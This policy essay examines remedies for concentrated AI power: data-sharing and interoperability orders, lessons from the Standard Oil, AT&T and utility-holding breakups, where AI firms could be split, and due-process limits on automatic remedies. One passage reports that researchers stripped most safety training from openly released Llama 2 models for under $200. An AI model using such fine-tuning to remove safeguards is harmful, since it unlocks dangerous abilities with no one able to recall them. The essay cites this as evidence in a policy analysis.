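The objection about device security is stronger, because a malicious assistant with access to email and payments can do harm immediately, whereas a leaked dataset is at least a week old. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, argued that phone makers already vet assistants and that the order removes this protection. The certification scheme addresses much of this argument, but it leaves Google some control over its rivals.

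Companies can also respond to an interoperability duty by withholding products. Apple launched live translation through its AirPods in September 2025 but delayed it in the EU by about three months, blaming the DMA. The Android order gives Google a similar option, because Google must share a new function with rivals only once its own services have it. Such delays hurt users, but they are weak evidence of how well the law works, since the company decides how long to wait and gains politically if users blame the EU.

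### Would sharing discourage investment?

Hirst (2026) reports in *EU order for Google search data draws concerns technical and political* that critics have compared the search-data order to expropriation. The economic version of this complaint is that nobody will build what they must later share at cost. This is right when the duty to share lowers a project's expected value below its cost. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and has an even chance of being worth $24 billion or nothing. Its expected value is $12 billion, so the company builds it. Now suppose rivals can rent it at cost if it succeeds but bear none of the loss if it fails, and that this cuts the value of a success to the owner to $18 billion. The expected value falls to $9 billion, and the company doesn't build.

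Research on telephone networks suggests that the worry about access duties reducing investment is reasonable but not decisive. The economists Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller studied more than 70 operators in 20 European countries and found that stricter access rules reduced investment. Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven found that letting rivals use British Telecom's lines had little effect on how many people got broadband but made connections faster.

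A cost-based price for search data should do little damage to investment, because Google collects the data anyway to run its own service, and it keeps its algorithms and the freshest week of information. A data center is a much harder case, because the price of computing capacity would have to compensate the company for the risk of building. In the example, the company would still build if access left it with at least $20 billion in the good outcome.

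### Access can strengthen other giants

A rival also has to be able to use what it gets. A July 2026 analysis by University of Antwerp researchers, reported by PPC Land, found that the DMA had moved about six million EU users to Firefox while Google kept roughly 90% of search. Google's share may have held partly because Firefox uses Google as its default search engine in most of Europe. According to the analysis, Microsoft's Bing and DuckDuckGo are likely to benefit first from the search data, because they have the engineers and machines to use it at once. Smaller European engines such as Ecosia and Qwant would have to build that capacity.

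The same is likely with AI assistants. OpenAI, with its large European audience, could gain more from both orders than any start-up. That may still be an improvement, since a strong rival can check a company better than the company can check itself. But a ladder meant to limit AI power should not move power from one company in a high tier to another. The EU's Data Act offers a precedent by giving people the right to share data from their connected devices with third parties other than gatekeepers. A ladder could likewise exclude recipients above a certain score, or charge them the full value of what they receive.

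Eligibility rules can also be too strict and exclude the firms that most need help. The €50 million test for young companies keeps out shell companies that only want the data, but it also keeps out good engineers with little money. Audits are a fixed cost that hardly matters to Microsoft but could stop a firm of 20 people from applying. A public body could pay for a small firm's first audit, at a cost that would be small compared with the market power at stake.

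### Access to frontier models

Access to the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, could mean any of three things, with very different risks. A company could release a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It could keep the weights and let others use the model over the internet. Or it could rent out computing capacity for others to train their own models.

Releasing a model's weights completely ends users' dependence on its developer, because nobody can switch off their copies, but it also means that nobody can recall a dangerous model. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the safety training from the largest of Meta's openly released Llama 2 chat models for less than $200. A duty to release weights would therefore give everyone access to all of a model's abilities, including any that help with weapons or cyberattacks.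 Such a duty could be acceptable for models whose abilities are already widely available, but it would be a poor automatic response to a company's market share.

Hosted access is safer because the developer can log requests, block some of them and close an account, but it can use the same powers to shut out a competitor. Similarly, a cloud company that rents out capacity and checks what its customers train can catch someone building a dangerous system, but it can also learn a rival's secrets. Reducing a company's power by taking control away from it therefore conflicts with making access safe, which requires somebody to keep control.

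Giving the screening to an independent body instead of the supplier could reduce this conflict. The body could check customers' identity and security, much as auditors will check the recipients of search data, and the supplier would have to serve everyone who passed. The supplier could suspend a customer in an emergency, but the body would have to confirm the suspension within days. Developers would also need protection against copying, since a rival can train its own model on another model's answers. The ban on replicating Google's search results could serve as a template, though breaches would be hard to detect.

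### Why somebody has to keep watching

In March 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give makers of competing servers the technical information they needed to work with Windows. Microsoft disputed what it had to disclose, delivered documentation that the Commission found inadequate, and at first wanted royalties of several percent of licensees' revenue. It complied only in October 2007, when it offered the information for a flat fee of €10,000. The Commission later fined it €899 million for the delay, and the General Court reduced the fine to €860 million.

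The incentive to delay is even stronger when the price is low. Wolters Kluwer points out that a patent owner usually wants more paying customers, so regulators worry about overcharging. Google, by contrast, would earn almost nothing from search-data fees and could lose users to each recipient, so it is tempted to delay sharing the data or to degrade it. The order also has no interim arrangement to give rivals some data during a price dispute.

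A written specification makes such tactics easier to spot. An auditor can check requirements like "at least 1,000 users" and "by 1 August 2027", whereas companies and regulators can argue for years over "share useful data". But specifications go out of date, especially in AI. The Android order deals with this by describing results more than technical methods, so Google can't avoid its obligations by redesigning a feature. Results are harder to check, though. An outside developer can test a published interface in an afternoon, while deciding whether rivals' access is "equally effective" to Gemini's takes engineers and judgment.

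Outsiders could do more of the monitoring if they had the information. The draft Android order would have required Google to publish monthly and half-yearly reports. The final version requires Google to supply a publishable version of its final report on each feature, but publishable versions of the other reports only if the Commission asks for them. Developers who use a feature every day will notice faults that officials miss, so withholding most of the progress reports seems a mistake.

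This limits how automatic the access tier can be. A high score could oblige a regulator to start drafting an access duty and finish by a fixed date, as the Commission did with Google in under six months. But people who understand the product still have to choose what the company must share, with whom and at what price, and they need enough staff to review those terms after every major release.

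## Do breakups reduce power, and could they work on AI firms?

An access duty leaves a company with a reason to undermine it. Khan's case for separation is that different owners would remove that reason.

Most of the evidence on whether breakups reduce power comes from four American cases. The cases against Standard Oil, AT&T and Microsoft began with accusations of misconduct. The *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* broke up utility groups because of their structure, whether or not a particular group had done anything wrong. That makes it the closest precedent for a breakup triggered by measured power.

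| Case | Trigger | Time from start to separation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | A court found an unlawful monopoly | 5 years (1906 to 1911) | The parent gave its shareholders its stakes in 33 other companies |
| Utility groups | The group was too scattered or had too many layers | About 17 years (1935 to 1952) | Each group kept one connected system and gave up the rest |
| AT&T | The government sued over an alleged monopoly, and AT&T settled | 9 years (1974 to 1984) | AT&T gave up its local telephone companies |
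| Microsoft | A court found an unlawful monopoly | No separation (suit in 1998, order in 2000, reversal in 2001) | The order would have split Windows from Microsoft's other software |

### Standard Oil, AT&T and Microsoft

By 1911 Standard Oil refined roughly two-thirds of American oil, down from about 90% in the 1880s. The breakup gave every shareholder a proportional piece of each successor, so John D. Rockefeller's stake of about a quarter of the old company became a stake of about a quarter in each new one. The successors mostly stayed in their old territories at first. Their shares rose so sharply that the breakup made Rockefeller much richer.

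The clearest benefit was to innovation. William Burton, a chemist at Standard's Indiana company, had found a way to get about twice as much gasoline from a barrel of oil, but headquarters in New York refused to pay for the equipment. After the breakup, the Indiana company's own board approved the spending, and the process was in use by 1913.

The effect on prices is much less certain. Cars were replacing kerosene lamps as the main use for oil, and new fields in Texas and Oklahoma were supplying new companies such as Gulf and Texaco, which were already taking business from Standard before the ruling. A comparison of prices before and after 1911 therefore reflects both these changes and the breakup. Separating their effects would require a second oil market that went through the same changes without a breakup, and none existed.

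AT&T owned most of the country's local telephone lines, the main long-distance network and the largest equipment maker. The Justice Department accused it of using the local lines to hold back rivals in the other two businesses. Under the settlement, AT&T kept long distance, equipment and most of its research arm, Bell Labs. The local lines went to seven new regional companies, and those companies had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms.

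AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to under half in 1996. Prices also fell, but the economists William Taylor and Lester Taylor found in 1993 that lower connection fees, which regulators controlled, could explain the entire drop up to then. The evidence from equipment-making is more encouraging, as Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes found that productivity there rose after the breakup as production moved to more efficient plants.

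In 2001, Robert Crandall, an economist at the Brookings Institution, reviewed the main American breakups and thought that only AT&T's had clearly helped consumers. He argued that requiring AT&T to connect rivals on equal terms would have helped them as much at lower cost. He pointed to Canada, which opened long-distance calling to competition in 1992 without splitting up Bell Canada. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Canada's new carriers could draw on technology and experience from the American market that the breakup had helped to open.

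The Microsoft case provides no evidence about the effects of a breakup, because an appeals court threw out the order. The court agreed that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its Windows monopoly, but faulted the trial judge for not holding a hearing on the disputed facts about the remedy. It also observed that most of the companies courts had broken up were formed by mergers, and such companies can be split along the boundaries of the original firms. A company that grew as one unit, as most AI laboratories did, might have to rebuild whole departments in each half.

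Microsoft accepted rules on its conduct instead. The Folio (2026) puts Windows' share of desktop operating systems at 92% when the government sued and about 91% in November 2007, when much of the settlement lapsed. Google and Apple became giants in the same period, partly by building products that depended less on Windows. The settlement may have protected them while they grew, or they may have succeeded anyway.

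### How the utility rule worked

In 1931 the 40 largest utility groups controlled 89% of American electricity output. Many were pyramids, in which a holding company (one that mainly owns shares in other companies) controlled other holding companies, which controlled the local utilities. *Organizational Form and Firm Performance* (Pérez-González, 2015) reports that Electric Bond and Share had more than 150 subsidiaries in 16 states under at least seven layers of ownership. In a chain of seven stakes, each just over half of the company below, the person at the top can control the utility at the bottom with a claim to less than 1% of its profits.

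A Federal Trade Commission investigation had documented many abuses by these groups, and state regulators struggled to follow costs across state lines. Misconduct therefore helped to pass the law, but nobody had to prove any to apply it. Section 11 gave the job to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, and worked in five steps:

1. The SEC examined the structure of every registered group. From January 1938 it had to limit each one, as soon as practicable, to a single integrated utility system and closely related businesses.
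2. A group could keep an additional system only if it passed three tests. The system could not stand alone without losing substantial economies, all the additional systems were in one state or in adjoining states (or a neighbouring country), and the combination was not so large that it impaired local management, efficient operation or effective regulation.
3. The SEC also had to flatten the pyramids, leaving at most two layers of holding companies above a utility.
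4. A group could propose its own plan. Otherwise the SEC held a hearing and issued an order, and the group had one year to comply, or two if it could show that one was not enough.
5. If the group failed to comply, the SEC could ask a court to take possession of it and appoint a trustee to sell its assets. The trustee could be the SEC itself.

The second step is the most worth copying for AI. By default, the group had to shrink, with an exception where separation would waste a lot of money. Being too large to regulate effectively was a reason to refuse the exception. The SEC could also revoke an order if the facts behind it no longer held.

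Other sections of the Act stopped the groups from growing back. A registered group needed the SEC's approval to buy a utility, and the SEC could approve only purchases that helped build an integrated system. The Act also addressed political power directly by banning registered groups from contributing to parties and candidates and requiring their lobbyists to report pay and expenses.

Burns (1938) told American lawyers in *The Simplification of Holding Company Systems* that the aim was to change the country's "utility holding company map". The change took much longer than the one-year deadline suggests. The groups fought even the duty to register until the Supreme Court upheld it in 1938. The SEC then invited voluntary plans, and in the first ones the groups mostly tried to justify keeping scattered holdings. The SEC opened formal proceedings against the largest groups in 1940, and some resisted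 until the Supreme Court upheld section 11 in 1946. By 1952 nearly every group had complied.

Under a structural rule, the government did not have to prove misconduct by each group, yet this was the slowest of the three completed breakups. That was partly because the SEC had to reorganise most of an industry rather than one company, and because a world war intervened. The groups also had an incentive to delay, since the rule let them operate as before while they litigated. A modern version would need interim limits, such as a freeze on acquisitions, from the day a company crossed the threshold.

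### What happened to the utilities

Pérez-González collected data on 291 utilities from 1937 to 1960. In 1935, 86% of them belonged to a holding company. By 1955, only 41% of those he could still trace belonged to one, and none had more than two layers of ownership above it.

In 1937 and 1939, before the SEC forced any separations, utilities in groups produced 25% more electricity from the same inputs than independent utilities and charged 23% less. That comparison alone would have counted against the breakup, but the groups may have bought the best utilities rather than improved them. The advantage also mostly disappeared in pyramids with four or more layers.

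To get around this problem, Pérez-González used the fact that section 11 depended on geography. For each group, he measured the share of companies that were at least 500 miles from the top parent in 1935. Utilities in the most scattered third were 52 percentage points more likely to be independent by 1955 than those in the least scattered third. He then tested whether the independence predicted by geography was associated with better performance. The less scattered groups gave him a comparison case, which Standard Oil lacks.

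Independence appears to have made the utilities more efficient and more profitable. Output from the same inputs rose by an estimated 25% to 35%, though the estimate is so imprecise that the true gain could be below 10%. The share of electricity lost fell by 2.2 percentage points, or about a fifth. Operating profit as a share of assets rose by 3 to 4.2 percentage points, from an average of about 9%. The efficiency gains came mainly from utilities that had already been doing well, which suggests that the groups had held back their best utilities.

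Customers did not clearly pay less on average. But utilities did cut their prices if they left groups that had fought the Act by claiming it would cause economic losses. These groups had probably been defending their ability to overcharge, which gives reason to be skeptical if an AI company predicts at a hearing that separation would be ruinous.

The method works only if a utility's distance from its parent did not affect its later growth in some other way. This assumption may not hold, because fast postwar growth in the South and West could have favoured utilities far from their New York owners. Pérez-González's results remain similar when he allows for differences between companies and states, but this doesn't remove the doubt entirely.

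Mahoney (2012), in *The Public Utility Pyramids*, reached a less favourable conclusion from share prices. The values of holding companies and their subsidiaries fell when Congress seemed more likely to pass the Act and rose when it seemed less likely. Mahoney takes this as evidence that outside shareholders had benefited from a controlling owner. Both studies can be right, because Mahoney measured what investors expected in 1935 and Pérez-González measured what the utilities later did. Some of the profits investors feared losing may also have come at customers' expense.

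Neither study measured political influence, although President Roosevelt had campaigned against the concentration of so many assets in so few hands. The breakup also didn't create much competition. A household still had one electricity supplier, but 40 groups no longer controlled most of the suppliers. This is both a strength and a limit of the precedent for AI power, since the worry is partly about how many decisions a few people can make across a whole economy.

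The law also needed a regulator for as long as it lasted. GAO's *Public Utility Holding Company Act* (2005) describes how the SEC was still reviewing the groups' transactions and examining how they divided costs among subsidiaries 70 years after the Act passed. *Time to Repeal the Public Utility Holding Company Act* criticizes the Act for requiring numerous routine reports and prior approval for most share and bond issues. Congress repealed it in 2005, effective February 2006 (Melnyk and Lamb, *PUHCA's Gone*, 2006). Six weeks later, Warren Buffett's Iowa-based utility group completed its purchase of PacifiCorp, an Oregon company, which the Act would have made very difficult.

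### Three recent refusals

American agencies have tried to break up large technology companies in three recent cases and lost every time, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. The judges gave different reasons, and each would matter for AI.

In the Google search case, which both sides have appealed, Judge Mehta refused in September 2025 to order the sale of Chrome because Google had not used the browser to impose the unlawful restrictions. He also thought AI chatbots had begun to give Google real competition. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reported that Alphabet's shares rose 45% in the following year, adding $1.3 trillion to its value. Enthusiasm about AI explains some of that rise, but investors did not expect the data-sharing duties he imposed to hurt Google much.

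The second case was about the tools that place advertisements on websites. Google owns AdX, an exchange where advertisers bid for space, and a tool that publishers use to sell it. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had unlawfully tied the two together. On 2 September 2026 she refused to order the sale of AdX, which she called "neither realistic nor needed" (quoted in TechSpot, *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*). She also refused to make Google release the auction logic of its publisher tool as open-source code (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*).

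Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, a critique of the ruling, describes the judge's reasons for not ordering a sale. A sale would be complex and take Google a great deal of work, and the government had not lined up a buyer. Courts also don't usually order sales in tying cases, and AI might disrupt this kind of advertising anyway. Montoya objects that interested buyers had testified but could hardly commit before inspecting the business. That criticism seems fair, because no serious company would agree to buy a huge trading system without examining it.

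Google must instead let its tools work with rivals' tools and may not favour its own exchange when it bids for advertisers. A monitor and a technical committee will check compliance for six years, although the government had asked for 15. The Department of Justice (2026) called these remedies "substantial relief" and said it was still considering its options. Google is appealing, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

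The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising tools in September 2025. Unlike the US court, it said that only a sale of part of the business would solve the problem (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). Nobody can yet say which authority was right, but if the Commission ordered a sale, it would allow a rare comparison of the two approaches.

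The last case began in December 2020, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge James Boasberg dismissed it after a trial in November 2025, because the FTC had not proved that Meta was still a monopoly given competition from TikTok and YouTube. In October 2026 the FTC was asking an appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). Meta replies that friends now write less than 15% of the posts people see in Facebook's feed and 5% of those on Instagram, figures that MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) quotes from its brief.

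The ruling shows how a breakup based on market power can fail because the market changes during the case. That may be the right outcome if competition really has arrived. Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google's ad tech empire* (2025) estimated that appeals would delay any sale Brinkema ordered until well into 2028, at least five years after the government sued. The AI market would almost certainly change before any judgment, so having the best model in 2023 would be a poor reason to break up a company in 2028.

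### Where could an AI company be cut?

Most proposals would separate one layer of the industry from another. A government could also divide a company within a layer, which has a different effect.

| Cut | Companies affected | Motive it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips from cloud and models | Google, Amazon | Keeping the best chips from rival clouds and laboratories | Nvidia's dominance in chips |
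| Cloud from models | Google, Amazon, Microsoft | Giving their own models cheaper or earlier computing capacity | The same few owners of machines |
| Models from applications | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Cutting off or copying customers with competing products | The same few leading models |
| Investment stakes from suppliers | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Nvidia | Favouring a laboratory the supplier partly owns | Long supply contracts |
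| One business into two competitors | Any dominant company | Charging more because customers have nowhere else to go | Whatever both successors depend on |

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums squared market shares, falls when a breakup divides a business within one market, but not when it separates businesses in different markets. Suppose a company has 40% of cloud computing and 40% of models. Separating the two businesses leaves both markets' indices unchanged, because each new company still has 40% of its market. Dividing the cloud business into equal halves cuts its contribution to the index from 1,600 to 800. Separating layers is therefore the remedy for favouritism, but reducing one company's control over machines requires dividing its business within a layer.

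Separating cloud from models looks like the best way to split AI firms by layer. Both businesses already deal with outside customers and suppliers, so contracts and prices exist for what each would need from the other. The main loss would be coordination. Google, for example, designs its AI chips partly to suit Gemini. Keeping the chips with the cloud business, as Narechania and Sitaraman would for now, would preserve coordination between those two but not the chip designers' close work with the model's developers.

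A boundary between models and applications would be harder to maintain. Separating the two businesses would have removed Anthropic's reason to worry about selling Claude to a company that OpenAI was about to buy. But a chatbot is little more than a model with an interface, and laboratories use what they learn from its users to improve the model. As models take over searching, remembering and using other software, a regulator would have to keep redrawing the boundary. The SEC's task was easier in this respect because power stations stay in one place.

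Investment stakes are the easiest thing to separate, since shares can be sold without moving machines or engineers. DuPont's stake in General Motors is a close precedent. The chemical company owned 23% of the car maker and sold it paint and fabrics. The government sued in 1949, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that the stake was unlawful because DuPont might use it to win General Motors' orders. DuPont finished disposing of the shares in 1965. Its stake was well short of a majority, as are most stakes that cloud and chip companies hold in AI laboratories.

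It is less clear that selling such stakes would make the laboratories independent. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025, but OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and selling the shares would not end that contract. A forced sale could also hurt a laboratory that needs the investor's money. For that reason, the Justice Department dropped its demand in the search case that Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, and asked for advance notice of new ones instead.

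### Copies, people and machines

Dividing one AI laboratory into two competitors raises problems that dividing up oil refineries did not. Unlike a refinery, which can go to only one successor, a model can be copied so that both have it. This seems at first to make a laboratory easier to divide than almost any other business, because both successors can start with its main product.

But the copied model would soon lose its value. New models overtake old ones so fast that both successor companies would have an outdated product within a year unless each could train a new one. Lasting strength comes from researchers, computing capacity, data and customers, and a court can't copy the first two. A second copy of the weights also gives thieves another place to steal them, so both companies would need security as strong as the original firm's.

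A court could assign half of an AI laboratory's staff to each of two successors, but it could not stop them from all joining the one with better prospects, and California law bans most agreements that would prevent such moves. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened within days to move to Microsoft. When AT&T broke up, the regional companies got their own research laboratory, Bellcore, whose staff included many people from Bell Labs. That worked partly because Bellcore served the local networks and Bell Labs served AT&T, whereas two halves of an AI laboratory would do the same work.

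Large computing clusters have an advantage mostly in training. A run that takes three months on a full cluster would take at least six on half of it, and by then a rival might be ahead. Answering users' questions is much easier to divide, since each question needs only a small part of the machines. Separating the cloud business from the model business avoids the problem by keeping the cluster whole. If the cluster itself were divided, the successor companies could be allowed to rent time on each other's machines for large training runs, which would preserve the scale but also some of the dependence that the breakup was supposed to end.

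The two successors to a divided firm might also race each other. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of teams competing to develop a very powerful AI first, and found that adding teams can raise the danger because each team gains by skimping on safety. The model assumes that the winner takes everything, which may be wrong, and separating a firm's layers need not add any teams. But the possibility of a race is a good reason to apply the same safety rules to both successors before the split takes effect.

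Companies separated by a breakup can also merge again. Exxon and Mobil, which descend from two of the largest parts of Standard Oil, merged in 1999. One of the seven regional companies split from AT&T bought two of the others, then bought AT&T itself in 2005 and took its name, and bought another regional company the next year. Regulators approved these mergers, sometimes for good reasons, since mobile phones and the internet had changed the telephone business. Still, unless a breakup comes with a lasting rule on mergers, a later government can allow the companies to recombine.

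The most neglected problem with breakups is probably who owns the resulting companies. When Standard Oil was broken up in 1911, Rockefeller kept the same share of each new company. Larry Page and Sergey Brin held just over half of the votes at Alphabet in 2025, so if Alphabet gave its shareholders proportional stakes in a new cloud company with the same voting rules, the two men would control both. That might matter little for prices if the managers competed, but it would defeat the purpose of a ladder concerned with a few people's power over society. A breakup order would have to make controlling owners either choose one company or give up their special voting rights in the other.

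### What a breakup adds to an access duty

Bell went through both sharing and separation, so its history allows the two to be compared. A 1956 settlement made it license all of its existing patents without royalties but left its telephone business intact. Martin Watzinger, Monika Schnitzer and colleagues found that other companies then built more on Bell's inventions outside telecommunications, but that the licences had no measurable effect within it, where Bell bought most of its equipment from its own subsidiary. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that innovation in telecommunications rose after the separation of 1984, and that companies unconnected with Bell were responsible for the increase.

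Too much else changed between 1956 and 1984 for this to be proof, but the explanation is plausible. It also shows a limit of access duties, which can't give a rival with good technology customers who are free to choose it. In AI, a small laboratory might get fair access to Google's machines and still fail because Google's own products would never use the laboratory's model. If the cloud, the model and the phone had different owners, each owner would have a reason to compare suppliers.

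Separation also helps where a regulator can't see favouritism. The Justice Department warned Brinkema that Google could adjust its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect", according to ABC News. A cloud company could easily favour its own AI laboratory in similar ways, by giving it slightly better scheduling, earlier repairs or more help from engineers. Such favouritism would be hard to prove, but the company would have no reason to engage in it if somebody else owned the laboratory.

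These are strong arguments for having a structural remedy available, but not for using it instead of access duties. A separated cloud company with 20% of the world's computing capacity could still overcharge all its customers equally. The AT&T settlement combined a structural remedy with access duties, and a judge supervised it for 12 years.

Before ordering a breakup, a government would need to know:

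- which layer gives the company its power, because a cut in the wrong place leaves that power intact;
- how much separation would cost, with the company having to prove any large loss, as under section 11;
- whether each part could survive, including which researchers would stay and where each would get its computing capacity;
- who would own and control the parts, and what would stop them from recombining;
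- who would be responsible for the security and safety of each copy of a model;
- whether an access duty had failed, or would fail because nobody could detect evasion.

A government can't collect all this quickly once a case has begun, and Brinkema's ruling shows how complexity and the lack of a buyer can defeat a breakup. Large American banks already have to file plans for winding them up if they fail. A government could likewise require an AI company in a high tier to keep an up-to-date separation plan, with separate accounts for its cloud, model and application businesses and a list of the contracts they would need. This requirement would cost far less than a breakup and be easy to cancel. It would also make it harder for the company to become too entangled to divide.

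## How far the law lets severe remedies follow automatically

Even with a separation plan on file, a government could not carry it out as soon as a company's score crossed a threshold. The US Constitution bars the government from taking property without "due process of law", which usually means giving the owner notice and a fair hearing, and EU law gives companies similar rights. Both systems still leave a lot of room for automatic triggers. How much can follow automatically depends mainly on how badly a mistake would harm the company and whether a later hearing could undo the harm.

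### Rules for everyone and decisions about one company

American lawyers usually start with two disputes over property taxes in Denver. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had divided the cost of paving a street among the owners of nearby land. They could object in writing but had no chance to argue their case, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that they had a right to a hearing. Colorado later raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40% without hearing any owner, and the Court allowed it in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes explained that the paving tax had fallen on a few people, each for individual reasons, whereas the increase applied to everyone. When a rule covers more than a few people, he wrote, they are protected by their power over those who make it.

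Congress could therefore require any company with more than 20% of the world's AI computing capacity to report how it uses its machines, without giving Google or Microsoft a hearing. But a company must have a chance somewhere to dispute the finding that it is over 20%. Suppose an agency puts a company's share at 24%, and the company replies that a competitor has a third of those machines on a five-year lease. If the rule counts leased machines as the customer's, the true share is 16% and the duty doesn't apply. Holmes's argument also depended on a chance to dispute the facts, since he assumed that any owner whose valuation was out of line with the rest could already have appealed.

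An AI threshold might also catch so few companies that a court would see it as a decision about those companies rather than a general rule. Holmes's point about political power leads to an odd result here, because three large AI companies have far more political power than the landowners of Denver did.

### Weighing an audit against a forced sale

American courts use a test from 1976 to decide whether a hearing must come first and how thorough it must be. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits before giving him a full hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* lists three factors:

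- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much more procedure would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure.

Eldridge lost partly because a claimant who won at the later hearing got full back payment, as the encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)* notes.

In a 1982 case about towed cars, Judge Richard Posner treated the factors as a comparison of costs and benefits. On that reading, extra procedure is worthwhile if

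fall in the chance of a mistake × cost of a mistake > cost of the extra procedure

Suppose a needless audit costs a company $2 million, and a prior hearing would cut the chance of one from 10% to 5%. The hearing would save $100,000 on average, less than the lawyers would cost. A mistaken forced sale might destroy $20 billion. If a hearing cut the chance of that mistake from 20% to 5%, it would save $3 billion on average, more than even a very long trial would cost. These figures are invented, and courts don't do such sums, but the gap is so wide that better figures would hardly change the conclusion that a prior hearing is worth its cost for a forced sale but not for an audit.

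Delay also has a cost. If the company used the year before the hearing to entrench itself, and this cost the public $5 billion, the formula would favour a sale before the hearing. Temporarily freezing the company's acquisitions and long contracts would be better, because it would reduce the cost of delay and still allow a hearing before any sale.

The tiers between an audit and a forced sale differ in how well a later hearing can repair a mistake. Mandatory review delays a harmless company by a few weeks. A regulator can lift a freeze on acquisitions, although by then the seller may have found another buyer. Access duties are harder to reverse, since a company can recover the shortfall if fees were too low but can't take back what a rival learned from shared data.

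Employment law makes a similar distinction. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state university could suspend a policeman without pay before hearing his side. But dismissing a public employee with job protection requires at least a short hearing first.

Even an automatic audit needs to allow for neutral review of its demands. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decisionmaker review the demand before facing a penalty for refusing. An AI company should probably have that chance if an auditor asks for something as sensitive as its model weights.

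### Acting against banks first and hearing them later

The most extreme exception to the requirement of a prior hearing comes from banking. In May 1946, a federal regulator put a conservator in charge of the Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association without notice. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court called this "a drastic procedure" but upheld it. A bank could not keep its customers' trust during an investigation, so holding a hearing first might have destroyed the business the hearing was meant to protect. Banking was also among the most closely supervised businesses, the grounds for a seizure were well established, and the association had accepted a federal charter on those terms. The association could demand a hearing within 14 days.

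Little of this applies to AI companies. News of an investigation can cause a run on a bank, but it has no similar effect on a data center. A company might respond by copying its weights abroad or signing long contracts that make separation harder, but a freeze would prevent that without a seizure. There are no established grounds for seizing an AI laboratory, and AI laboratories don't need federal charters. Prompt corrective action, under which regulators take over banks with too little capital, is therefore a weak legal precedent for the most severe tier of AI intervention.

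The suspension of individual bankers is a more useful model. In December 1986, a grand jury indicted the president of a small Iowa bank for making false statements to his regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which suspended him the next month without first holding a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the procedure in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). The suspension was temporary, and the banker was entitled to a decision within 90 days of requesting a hearing. The justices also relied heavily on the grand jury, an independent body that had already found probable cause to believe he had committed a crime.

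An AI score would lack that independence if the agency that calculated it also imposed the tier. A separate statistical office or an outside auditor could calculate it. Figures that a company declares itself are safer still, because the company can hardly complain that it had no chance to give its views on them. OpenAI, for example, supplied the figure of 159.1 million European search users for ChatGPT.

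The closest American precedent for tying remedies to a score may be *Dixon v. Love* (1977), about driving licences. Illinois revoked the licence of any driver whose traffic convictions had led to three suspensions within ten years. The Supreme Court didn't require a hearing before the revocation, partly because the driver could have contested each conviction in court. A footnote in *Mallen* quotes a lower court's suggestion that a completely automatic suspension might need no hearing, because the agency would have nothing to decide. Supporters of automatic tiers could build on both cases, but only where the facts are settled, as they are once a court has convicted a driver. A company's share of computing capacity is harder to settle because it depends on disputed choices about how to count leases, joint ventures and idle chips.

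The later hearing also has to come soon enough to matter. New York suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug, under a rule that presumed him at fault unless he proved otherwise. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed the state to suspend him before a hearing but objected that he might well serve the full suspension before he got one. By the same reasoning, a 60-day freeze on an AI company's acquisitions would be vulnerable to challenge if the hearing took place on day 90.

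### Breakups ordered by statute

The 1935 utility law is the best American authority for breaking up companies because of their structure. The North American Company argued that it had committed none of the abuses that led Congress to act, and asked for a chance to prove it. The U.S. Supreme Court refused in *North American Co. v. SEC* (1946). It held that Congress could legislate for the whole class of companies to remove "potential, if not actual, sources of evil" without waiting for harm to occur.

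The U.S. Supreme Court also accepted political power as a reason. Its decision in *American Power & Light Co. v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (1946) quotes a Senate report that described the utility groups as "too big to permit the functioning of democratic institutions". Congress could give the same reason for a law about AI power, and it would not have to let each company show that it had behaved well.

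But neither breakup was automatic, because the SEC had to give each group notice and a hearing on whether it fitted the statute's description. In *American Power & Light*, the SEC ordered the dissolution of two companies in the middle of a pyramid. The parent used one of them to control utility businesses worth $729 million with an investment of $10 million, a ratio of 73 to 1. That ratio was strong evidence, but the SEC also found that the two companies did no useful work, which nobody could find about Google's cloud business.

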